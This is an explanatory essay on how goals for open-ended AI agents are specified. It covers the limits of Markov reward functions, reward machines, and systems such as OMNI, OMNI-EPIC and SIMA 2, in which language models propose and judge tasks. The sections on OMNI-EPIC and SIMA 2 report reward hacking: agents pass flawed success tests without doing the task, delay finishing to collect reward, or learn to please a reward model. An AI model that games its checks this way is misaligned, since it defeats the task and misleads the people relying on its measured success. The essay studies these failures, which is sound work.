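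Research on children's play also describes invented goals. *Not Playing by the Rules* notes that children in an experiment will shake a box of marbles for longer when it is harder to work out what is inside. Left alone with the same box, they might roll the marbles across the table or put the box on top of them to make a toy car. *The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* summarises an earlier theory by Chu and Schulz, in which players go to unnecessary trouble for rewards they have made up. For example, children who decide that the red spots on the floor are lava have to take a longer route across the room. In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, Chu argues that the diversity of these goals sets human play apart from other animals' play.

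If this is right, learning progress is an incomplete guide to which goals are worth having. Someone who already parks well doesn't get better at parking by using another thousand spaces, so a curriculum like MAGELLAN's would include little parking practice. The benefit would come from the planning around parking, which a success rate for parking doesn't measure.

The argument is about people, but nobody has shown that artificial agents benefit in the same way. In IMAGINE, random strings of words brought the agent no significant gain, which is some evidence that arbitrary goals must at least make sense. A search procedure would also struggle to distinguish Wild's goal from clicking every pixel whose coordinates add up to a prime number, because both are easy to score and have no practical use. One difference is that somebody wanted to pursue Wild's goal, but a scoring program doesn't record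 that.

### Friendship, taste, meaning and institutions

Suppose a system had both a scoring language and a judge like MineCLIP, in a simulator with other people and all the necessary objects. The bedroom game generator would still propose none of the goals below, because it only recombines throwing, stacking and tidying. A generator that learned from what people film and write about would do better. My own judgement of how such a system would fare is necessarily rough:

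| Goal | Expressible? | Checkable? | Likely to come up in what people film and write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park in every space of a car park | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Become friends with a neighbour | Only in words | Outward signs only | Yes |
| Decorate a room to your own taste | Only in words | Only by asking you | Yes |
| Live a meaningful life | Only in words | No | Yes |
| Pass a driving test | Yes | Yes, from the examiner's decision | Yes |

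<br>

Counting visits or messages between neighbours would not reliably measure friendship, because people can visit each other every week out of politeness, and good friends may not meet for years. An agent that only maximized the number of visits would soon annoy its neighbours. As with teaching another player in XLand, success depends on what the other person thinks and would do later.

Taste in games is difficult to model because people differ so much. Raters' agreement on how fun the games would be to play was only 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A learned judge can predict the average opinion, but that average may not match any individual's opinion. Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting separate versions of their fitness function to individual people, which would mean asking each person for examples.

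Meaning is harder still, because people often work out what they want while they pursue it. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that setting a goal changes how people represent their situation, options and outcomes. But a scoring program uses the same list of predicates throughout. Davidson and colleagues suggest representing a vague goal as several possible programs, each with a probability. This could represent someone's uncertainty between earning more and spending more time with family, but not an aim they haven't thought of yet. *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson and Gureckis, 2024) expresses doubt that reward functions alone can represent every goal. A later section covers the formal limits.

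Goals that institutions set are the easiest of the four, because people have already written the rules and others apply them, so the system only needs the result. But a simulator would need a good stand-in for the driving examiner. If the stand-in only checked a list of manoeuvres, an agent could pass while driving dangerously between them. Institutions also change their rules, as Leibo and colleagues point out, so someone would have to keep the simulated test up to date.

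Davidson and colleagues give "I want to do well in school" as an example of a goal they don't know how to turn into a program. The school measures part of this goal, and a program could read the marks on a report card, but the pupil might also mean making friends or learning to enjoy history.

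## Goals that a reward function cannot express

Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "I want to do well in school," but one might exist. Researchers have proved that the most common kind of reward function cannot express some other goals.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number the agent receives (recounted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). If this "reward hypothesis" is true, a space that contains every reward function contains every goal.

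Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is Enough* (2021) with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It makes a different claim, that maximizing reward is enough to produce intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. In a complex enough world, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help it and set up a pebble-collecting company. Even if the paper's claim is right, the agent's only goal is still to collect pebbles, so the example doesn't show that reward functions can express the goals people have.

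*Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an article in TechTalks, objects that the argument is circular, because it equates intelligence with achieving goals and then measures success by reward. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximizing reward can't explain many of the abilities on the list. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce learning and imitation, but they think an agent needs separate rewards to balance conflicting aims. They also warn that an agent that collects pebbles without limit could be dangerous.

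### Three ways to state a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined the reward hypothesis mathematically. They studied Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on anything earlier. Their environments have finitely many states, and their policies always take the same action in the same state. A designer can state a task in three ways:

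- As a set of acceptable policies. The reward function must give all of these the same return and every other policy a lower one.
- As an ordering of policies, for example into great ones, good ones and ones to avoid. The returns must follow this order.
- As an ordering of trajectories, which are records of states and actions. One example is to prefer reaching a goal safely in under 30 steps, or just a halfway point in under 20, to anything else.

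For each of the three, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function captures. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates the result for sets of policies by restating it as if it held in every finite environment. An environment with only one possible action has only one policy and therefore no such task.

### The two-lamp example

The simplest counterexample has two states that alternate whatever the agent does. For example, a robot moves back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, and on each visit it switches on either a red lamp or a blue one. Its task is to use a different colour in each room, and it doesn't matter which room gets which.

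Suppose the designer tries rewards of 3 for red and 1 for blue in the kitchen, and 2 for red and 4 for blue in the hall. Ignoring the discount, the four possible policies earn:

| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Red | Red | No | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The two acceptable policies earn 10 between them, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Other numbers won't help. Let k(x) be the reward for colour x in the kitchen and h(y) the reward for colour y in the hall. A robot that starts in the kitchen and always uses these colours has the return

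V(x, y) = k(x) + γh(y) + γ²k(x) + γ³h(y) + … = [k(x) + γh(y)] / (1 − γ²)

Adding up the returns of the acceptable policies gives

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = [k(red) + k(blue) + γh(red) + γh(blue)] / (1 − γ²)

and V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) comes to exactly the same. If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, their sum would have to be larger, so no Markov reward function can express the task. The reward function scores each room separately, whereas "different" describes a relation between the rooms.

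A designer can easily make just one of the acceptable policies the best. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a recipe for any single policy of this kind, which is to give a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. If the designer rewards red in the kitchen and blue in the hall, the robot will learn that arrangement, which is acceptable. But the opposite arrangement, which is just as good, gets the lowest return of the four arrangements. If the red bulb in the kitchen burns out, the robot will use blue in both rooms, because it still earns +1 for blue in the hall.

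*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a more general reason why the whole ranking of policies matters. In complex environments, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward function also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

### Finding a reward function when one exists

Abel and colleagues also devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards for each action in each state. Each reward's weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state.

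Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm lists their neighbours, meaning unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses linear programming to find rewards that give all the acceptable policies equal returns and every neighbour a return lower by at least ε, with ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is above 0, the algorithm outputs the rewards. Otherwise, no suitable reward function exists. In the lamp example, the neighbours are "red in both rooms" and "blue in both rooms", and the largest possible ε is 0, so no reward function works.

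It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with their neighbours, because a series of improvements, each changing the policy in a single state, can turn any policy into the best one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through a neighbour before it reaches an acceptable policy. Each step improves the policy, so if the neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies, the starting policy is too.

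The researchers ran this algorithm on random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Some sets were inexpressible in nearly every setting they tried, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the policies in a set became less alike. The lamp example is therefore not a rare exception. However, people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment can't show how many human goals are inexpressible.

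The algorithm also requires a designer who knows the environment and can list the acceptable policies. Even a small environment, with 100 states and two actions in each, has about 10³⁰ policies. Even when a task has a suitable reward function in each of two environments, there may be no single function that works in both.

### Adding memory

The lamp task becomes expressible if the state includes the colour the robot has just used in the kitchen. This splits the hall into two states, "hall after red" and "hall after blue". The designer gives a reward of 1 for using blue in the first and red in the second, and 0 for everything else. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 per round trip, and both unacceptable ones earn nothing.

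In principle, the same trick works for any reward that depends on the past, because the state could include the agent's entire history. But the number of histories grows exponentially: with two choices per step, there are more than a million after 20 steps. The agent would also never be in the same state twice, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. In the lamp task, the agent only has to remember one colour, but someone has to know that the colour matters.

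### Reward machines

A reward machine keeps only the part of the history that the task needs. It has a finite number of states, and events in the environment move it between them and produce rewards. The state machine in the Minigrid example, which tracked whether the agent had been to a ball before going to a red square, is a reward machine.

A machine for "knock, then enter the house" looks like this:

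```
NOT KNOCKED --- knock (reward 0) ---> KNOCKED --- enter (reward 1) ---> DONE
     |
     +--------- enter (reward 0) ---> FAILED
```

A separate program, the labelling function, detects knocks and entries. Other events don't change the machine's state. The agent observes this state as well as the environment, so it can distinguish standing at the door before knocking from standing there afterwards. (XLand's state-only rewards needed a vanishing object to mark this difference.) The machine multiplies the number of states by at most four, however long the episode lasts. As *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains, including the machine's state makes a history-dependent reward Markov, so standard learning algorithms still work.

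*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express the ordering in the alternating-state example. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this eventually happens", can express it too, but it can't express some other orderings that ordinary rewards can.

Because a reward machine has a fixed number of states, it can't count without limit. For example, if the goal is to lay one plate for each guest who has arrived, a machine with enough states can handle up to ten guests, but no reward machine can handle every possible number of guests. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes an extended version that can count without limit.

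People used to write reward machines by hand, which takes expertise. *ARM-FM* (Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write them instead. The model (GPT-4o, from 2024, in most experiments) receives a written description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes the machine, along with Python code for the labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticizes the result over several rounds, and a person can also correct it. During training, the agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction, so what it learns about "pick up a blue key" can help it with "pick up a red key".

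On three difficult Minigrid tasks, agents trained this way earned close to the maximum reward, while the comparison agents made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, whereas an agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

These results show that language models can divide a task into useful steps and write code to detect them. The intermediate rewards made it easier to learn to get the diamond, but a reward for the diamond alone already specifies that goal, so the results don't show that language models can express goals that ordinary rewards can't.

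### When do preferences fit a reward function?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, and give five conditions:

1. **Completeness.** For any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
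2. **Transitivity.** If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
3. **Independence.** If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
4. **Continuity.** If you like apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between the two is exactly as good to you as a banana.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same experience t to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of your preference between them by some number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

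The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility function u that gives a number to each whole history. The reward for a step can then be the change in utility that the step brings, but calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes this requirement. If t·A means t followed by A, it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

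Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward function that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent preferences if and only if those preferences meet all five conditions. The discount factor may vary from step to step.

The lamp task violates the fifth condition. Let A be "blue in the hall" and B be "red in the hall". The designer prefers A after red in the kitchen, but B after blue in the kitchen. Under the condition, γ(t) is never negative, so an earlier experience can weaken or cancel a preference but not reverse it.

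### Several aims at once

Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children who both want it. Giving it to either child leaves the other with no chance of going, while tossing a coin gives each a chance of 1/2. A parent who cares most about the child with the lower chance will prefer the coin toss. However, if the reward depends only on who gets the ticket, the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for giving the ticket to each child, so it can't be higher than both.

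Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward function can replace several only if the designer's ranking of policies matches a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes rankings by the worst score, rankings that put one aim strictly before another, and rankings that maximize one reward while keeping another above a minimum. *Reward is Enough* points out that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of aims, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that people often want other kinds of trade-off.

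A designer can express more goals by keeping several rewards separate instead of combining them into one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for every set of policies of the kind that Abel and colleagues studied, there is a set of rewards that characterizes it. In the lamp example, one reward could count red lamps and the other blue ones. The designer could then accept only policies that earn at least 1 of each reward per round trip, which are exactly the two intended policies.

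### Risk

Many people would take $900,000 for certain over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. This preference is consistent with the first four conditions, because the second million may be less useful than the first. But it is difficult to express with a Markov reward function, which assigns a reward at each step regardless of how much the agent already has.

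In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it adds the opposite of the number it received, its total is always 1. A designer who scores policies by subtracting more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, but the agent can follow that policy only if it remembers the first number. Adding the running total to the state would give the agent that information.

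The limitation is quite general for reward functions without such memory. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward function can give every possible trajectory a return equal to a standard risk-averse score, such as the logarithm, of its return under another Markov reward function. A designer who knows a particular environment in detail can sometimes avoid this limitation, but the resulting reward function may not work in other environments.

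### Goals about what is possible

Skalse and Abate also introduce "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state," which an agent can satisfy without ever going back.

A designer can express the goal of always having a way back by penalizing the states that have none, but the list of those states changes with the environment. For example, going through a door is harmless unless it locks behind the agent, which depends on the building. Skalse and Abate proved that if a goal really depends on what is possible, no ordinary reward function expresses it in every environment. The reward function would need a model of each environment as an extra input. This is a particular problem for open-ended agents, which are supposed to keep meeting new environments.

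A goal that no Markov reward function can express may still be learnable. Researchers have specialized algorithms for some multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

### Which human goals break the conditions?

Goals that involve taking turns, returning favours or keeping promises break the fifth condition if the state leaves out the past. For example, whose turn it is to wash up depends on who did it last. These goals are common, but adding a little memory to the state is enough to meet the condition.

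The parent's preference for a coin toss violates the independence axiom if only the final owner of the ticket counts. If the history also records how the parent decided, a reward function can reward a fair procedure.

Someone who puts one aim absolutely first violates continuity, because they would not accept even a tiny extra risk to that aim for the sake of something else. Most parents who say that nothing matters more than their child's safety still drive the child to the cinema. This suggests that they give safety a very large weight rather than absolute priority, and a weighted sum can represent that.

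Failures of completeness, where someone can't rank two options, are harder to fix. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that may be impossible to compare. Someone choosing between becoming a nurse and becoming a musician may also be unable to rank the two. If they were indifferent, a small pay rise for nurses would settle the choice, but someone who can't compare the careers could remain undecided. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward functions can't encode goals that involve incomparable values. A designer could still write a reward function that favours one career, but it would encode a preference the person doesn't have.

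Friendship seems to be partly a modal goal, meaning that it depends on what people would do as well as what they do. A good friend would help you in a crisis even if no crisis ever comes, so a record of what happened can't fully determine whether you have achieved friendship.

People often choose inconsistently in experiments, but this doesn't by itself show that their goals break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues point out that what people want is different from how they behave when they try to get it.

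### Expressible goals that nobody can write down

For an agent meant to cover human activity, a more common obstacle is probably that nobody knows how to write the reward function. None of these theorems rules out a reward function for building a haunted house or decorating a room to your taste. If your preferences between rooms meet the five conditions, a suitable reward function exists. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm to construct it, but the algorithm needs your preferences as input, and you may not know them until you see the rooms.

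Vamplew and colleagues argue that describing a squirrel as maximizing a reward for survival doesn't help anyone build a reward function that would make a machine behave like a squirrel. Even the harm from small household accidents is hard to put into numbers. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper on the difficulty of deciding how many dollars to charge a robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

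Simple goals are easy to misstate, too. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and tries to beat her previous day's time to stay motivated. If she rewards herself for each improvement but doesn't penalize herself for getting slower, she can collect the most reward by alternately slowing down and speeding up forever.

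## OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and SIMA 2: language models that propose tasks and judge success

Most goals are hard to turn into reward functions, and an open-ended agent needs a new reward function for every task. One approach is to have a language model propose each task and work out how to check whether the agent has completed it. Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, who helped develop this approach, had earlier worked on POET, a system that generates new terrain but keeps the same goal.

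### POET changes the terrain but not the reward

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that the system generated. The walkers move from left to right through a two-dimensional world. Five settings describe each course: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness.

POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

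1. **Make new courses.** POET randomly changes the settings of courses on which the agent already scores at least 200. It tries a copy of that agent on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it prefers courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. **Train.** Each agent practises on its own course.
3. **Transfer.** POET tries the agents on one another's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

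The reward at each step is the same on every course. It is −100 if the walker falls, and otherwise

130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (effort of the motors)

A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

The courses soon became too hard for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues trained new agents directly on three of them, with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These agents learned to walk up to the first serious obstacle and stop, because falling carried a penalty of 100 and standing still carried none. POET's own agents passed 230 on all three courses because they had learned on easier ones first.

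In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured how long new, useful courses keep appearing. They counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents produced so far and that an agent later solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. Its five settings allow only a few kinds of regular obstacle, so it gradually ran out of courses that were both new and solvable.

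They then replaced the five settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow during the run, so in theory it can describe any landscape. They therefore needed a measure of novelty that doesn't refer to stumps or gaps, so they compared courses by how the agents rank on each. An agent that walks with one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps, so the two courses count as very different.

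The new version was still finding and solving new courses after 60,000 rounds, or about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect it to level off too, because this walker will eventually run out of new courses it can physically cross. However varied the ground becomes, the reward function gives the walker no reason to turn round, carry something or stop beside a particular stump. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the reward function would ultimately have to change as well.

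### OMNI filters out boring tasks

When the goals vary as well as the terrain, there are far too many tasks to choose from. Selecting tasks by learning progress excludes those the agent has mastered or can't yet begin to learn, but not pointless ones. For example, a household robot could keep improving for years at laying out cutlery in slightly different arrangements.

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) added a second filter, a language model that predicts which tasks people would find interesting. Earlier researchers had tried to define interest with formulas for novelty or surprise, but their agents kept finding trivial ways to score well. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that people write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing should already have learned to tell interesting tasks from boring ones.

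The prompt contains the aim for the agent, "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", along with a description of the simulated world, a list of the tasks that the agent already does well, and a few worked examples. The model then classifies each remaining task as interesting or boring, and OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001.

Suppose one interesting task has a learning-progress weight of 0.2 and 90 boring tasks have weights of 0.3 each. With learning progress alone, the interesting task gets 0.2/27.2 of the practice, or less than 1%. The filter cuts the boring tasks' total weight from 27 to 0.027, so the interesting task gets 0.2/0.227, or 88%.

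### Tests in two fixed sets of tasks

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that repeat these with different numbers, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 dummy tasks at which the agent always fails. The second test used 1,364 kinds of instruction in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors, keys and balls. The table gives the median number of tasks that agents learned in ten runs, where "learned" means succeeding at least 20% of the time:

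| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter, all tasks | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 |

OMNI's agents learned more tasks overall in Crafter even though they rarely practised the boring ones. This is probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood already has most of the skill it needs to collect seven.

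The language model's choices were also nearly as useful as those of an oracle built to give the right answers, but the researchers had decided those answers themselves, without asking other people what was interesting. In two further versions of the Crafter test, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones ("collect wood and make stone pickaxe") or rewordings of them ("gather wood"), so in all three versions "boring" meant redundant. The experiments show that a language model can recognise redundant tasks, which learning progress can't do, but they don't test whether it can tell a worthwhile new skill from a worthless one.

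### A reward function for any task

In Crafter and BabyAI, the researchers supplied the tasks and the simulator could check them all. If a language model can propose any task, the system also needs what Zhang and colleagues call a "universal reward function", which can judge success on any task.

Their answer was to have GPT-4, which proposed the tasks, also write the check. They tried this in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. GPT-4 received a list of tasks that the agent did well and another of tasks it couldn't do yet, and returned new ones. For an agent that could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't pick anything up, it proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. With each task came a sequence of conditions in code. For the potato, the agent has to see the potato, then see the knife, and then the potato has to be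 sliced. (These conditions don't require the agent to use the knife.)

After a million steps of training, OMNI's agents had learned a median of 13 tasks, this time with a success rate above 60%. Agents that practised randomly generated tasks learned two when learning progress guided the choice of task, and none when it didn't. The comparison favours OMNI because the random tasks could have up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread, while GPT-4 had instructions to propose tasks the agent could learn. That difference has little to do with how interesting the tasks were. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could judge what was feasible in a kitchen.

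The kitchen's tasks are also limited to the properties that AI2-THOR records. It records whether an object is open, sliced or in the sink, so "slice the bread" can be checked, but "slice the bread thinly enough for sandwiches" may not be.

### OMNI-EPIC writes the whole environment

The next system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), can create new environments as well as new goals. Language models write the program for each environment, including its objects, moving parts, reward function and success test. The programs run in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The agent controls a small wheeled robot modelled on R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which can drive forwards and backwards, turn, jump or do nothing.

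One round goes like this:

1. **Look in the archive.** The archive holds every task so far, both learned and failed, and starts with three written by people. The system picks a task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads these examples and describes a new task in words. Its instructions ask for something both interesting and learnable.
3. **Write the code.** A language model turns the description into a Python program. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
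4. **Check for interest.** A language model compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards it if the model judges it uninteresting.
5. **Train.** The agent starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
6. **Test and store.** If the agent passes the success test, the task goes into the archive as learned. If it doesn't, the model revises the environment, for example by removing obstacles, and the agent tries again. After a set number of revisions, the task goes into the archive as failed.

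In one run, a starting task was to cross a bridge with gaps. The model proposed a bridge with moving segments, which the agent also learned to cross. The model later proposed a rainbow-coloured bridge with both gaps and moving segments. The agent started with the policy it had learned for the moving segments and learned to cross the new bridge too.

Failures also affected later tasks. After the agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks about crossing platforms didn't involve pushing anything across them. When it failed on a course full of obstacles, the next version had fewer. In this run, the agent learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the system rejected one as uninteresting.

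Faldor and colleagues tested several parts of the design by removing them. Agents that started each task from an existing policy succeeded on a median of 63% of tasks, compared with 37% for agents that started from scratch. When the proposing model received only the agent's successes, it kept generating tasks like those the agent had already failed, and the agent learned only seven tasks. When the prompt left out the instructions about learnability, the agent learned none. These last two results come from single runs, but the differences are large.

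The researchers also ran 200 rounds without training, assuming that the agent succeeded every time. The tasks included crossing bridges, scoring goals, delivering objects and searching a two-storey building for a missing person. They were more varied than those from versions without the archive or the interest checks. But a task that no agent has tried may not work. In one task, the robot has to clear a building site by picking up bricks, metal and planks and putting them in bins. The robot has no way to pick anything up, and the bins are coded as solid blocks. The program counts a brick as picked up when the robot touches it, and as in the bin when it touches the outside of the bin.

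### Mistakes in the reward code

Earlier systems such as Eureka (2023) had used language models to write reward code for simulated robots, but Faldor and colleagues point out that Eureka didn't choose tasks based on what an agent had already learned. Two neighbouring tasks from the run with the bridges show what can go wrong when nobody checks the code.

In task 18, the robot has to push a large cube into a circular target zone. Let c be how much closer the robot came to the cube during a step, z how much closer the cube came to the zone, and Δt the length of the step. The reward is

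r = 1 + c/Δt + z/Δt + b

where b is 10 if the cube is in the zone and 0 otherwise. The constant 1 encourages the robot to stay on the platform. However, the attempt ends as soon as the cube enters the zone, so the robot can collect the 10 only once. Ignoring the discount and the small reward for the last push, it earns more by leaving the cube just outside for twelve steps than by pushing it in at once. The reward function therefore discourages the robot from finishing the task unless time is running out.

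Task 19 has the same cube, zone and arena size. This time the attempt continues after the cube arrives, so the robot no longer has a reason to wait. But the new code mistakenly measures the distance from the robot to the zone instead of from the cube to the zone. A robot that drives into the zone without the cube therefore gets the reward for delivering it and passes the success test.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success test is harder to exploit than the reward function because the agent doesn't train on the test. This helps when only the reward function is wrong. In task 19, however, the language model wrote both together and made the same mistake in both, so the test can't reveal the error in the reward function.

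In a third task, the robot must push a box against a wall, climb onto the box and jump onto the top of the wall. The success test checks only whether the robot is touching the wall, so the robot can pass by driving round the box and bumping into the wall.

To find out how common such errors were, the researchers showed 50 people videos of the robot's attempts and asked whether it had done each task. Their answers matched the success tests 72.7% of the time. But in the run described above, the agent passed the tests on 16 of the 22 tasks it trained on, so a person who called every attempt a success would have matched the tests just as often.

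Language models have become much better at programming since 2024, so mistakes like measuring the wrong distance should be rarer now. But better programming doesn't help with tasks like arranging boxes to look like an elephant, because nobody knows what to measure. Faldor and colleagues suggested having a model judge these tasks from images of the attempt, but when they tried this, they found the models of the time too inaccurate.

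### Voyager: new skills without training

A system can also use a language model's proposals without reinforcement learning. In Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent, GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's inventory and the tasks it has already completed, then writes a program to carry it out. GPT-4 also checks the result and suggests corrections. If the program works, Voyager saves it in a library for later programs to call. GPT-4's weights never change, so Voyager learns only by adding programs to this library.

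This was enough for Voyager to work through much of Minecraft's technology tree, the sequence in which simple tools make better ones possible. But its programs call ready-made commands for actions like moving and digging. Zhang and colleagues see this as a limitation, because someone has to write such commands for each new world. An agent that learns its actions directly doesn't need them, but it does need much more computation.

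### SIMA 2 learns from a model that watches

By late 2025, models that interpret video were good enough for a system to train on their judgements. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes such a system. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, that plays three-dimensional video games. It sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing, then by reinforcement learning on tasks with hand-made checks, in seven commercial games and three research simulators.

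In a new game, SIMA 2 can keep learning without more human examples. One Gemini model, the task setter, uses the current situation to generate an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The reward model applies written criteria, including whether the agent did the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The researchers adjusted these criteria until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of videos.

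Setting and scoring tasks was much easier for language models than playing the games. Without training on games, Gemini Pro succeeded at only 7.0% of the SIMA Team's game tasks, and the smaller model that SIMA 2 is based on succeeded at 3.2%.

The team tested this process in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village that SIMA 2 had not trained on. They began with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening the workshop hut's menu. At first the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game.

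These scores come from the same reward model that trained the agent, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning to score higher with that model without playing better. People might not agree that the agent plays better than they do. The agent also practiced these same tasks repeatedly.

A second experiment in ASKA gives better evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks, and it gave the agent more practice at skills with low scores, including using ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. Afterwards, people directed the agent through the game's technology tree. Within an hour it had built a shelter, and it got much further than SIMA 2 had before this training. The game's rules determine whether a shelter exists, so this progress doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. People still set the focus of the practice by prompting the task setter to concentrate on gathering, crafting,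 menus and building.

### Generated worlds as training grounds

ASKA is a finished game with a fixed set of things to do. The SIMA Team also trained the agent in worlds from Genie 3, a neural network that turns a written description into a realistic scene and generates what the player sees after each action. A designer can describe a street or a forest instead of building it object by object.

A reward model that judges video is especially useful in generated worlds. The kitchen simulator records whether the potato is sliced, so code can check it. Genie 3 produces images, so a person or a model has to look at them to judge whether the agent succeeded.

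The agent practised only in urban scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, so some of what it learned was more general than the layout of particular streets. However, nearly all of these tasks involved finding something and going to it, and the same kind of reward model supplied the scores.

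The SIMA Team presents this as a first step towards an agent that could keep inventing and learning tasks forever. Two other limits may hold the agent back before it runs out of worlds. SIMA 2 has a short memory, because a long one would make it react too slowly, and it has difficulty with long tasks that need many steps and checks along the way. For example, it would struggle to learn to run a village for a year, even though a task setter could easily propose that task.

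### Do these models know what people find interesting?

Hughes and colleagues write that language models "capture human notions of interestingness" because they learned from so much human data. They cite *OMNI*, whose experiments tested whether a model can recognise redundant tasks. Faldor and colleagues asked people whether the robot had succeeded, but not whether the task was worth doing. The SIMA Team collected human judgements of how well an agent had played. None of these projects asked people which of the proposed tasks they would choose.

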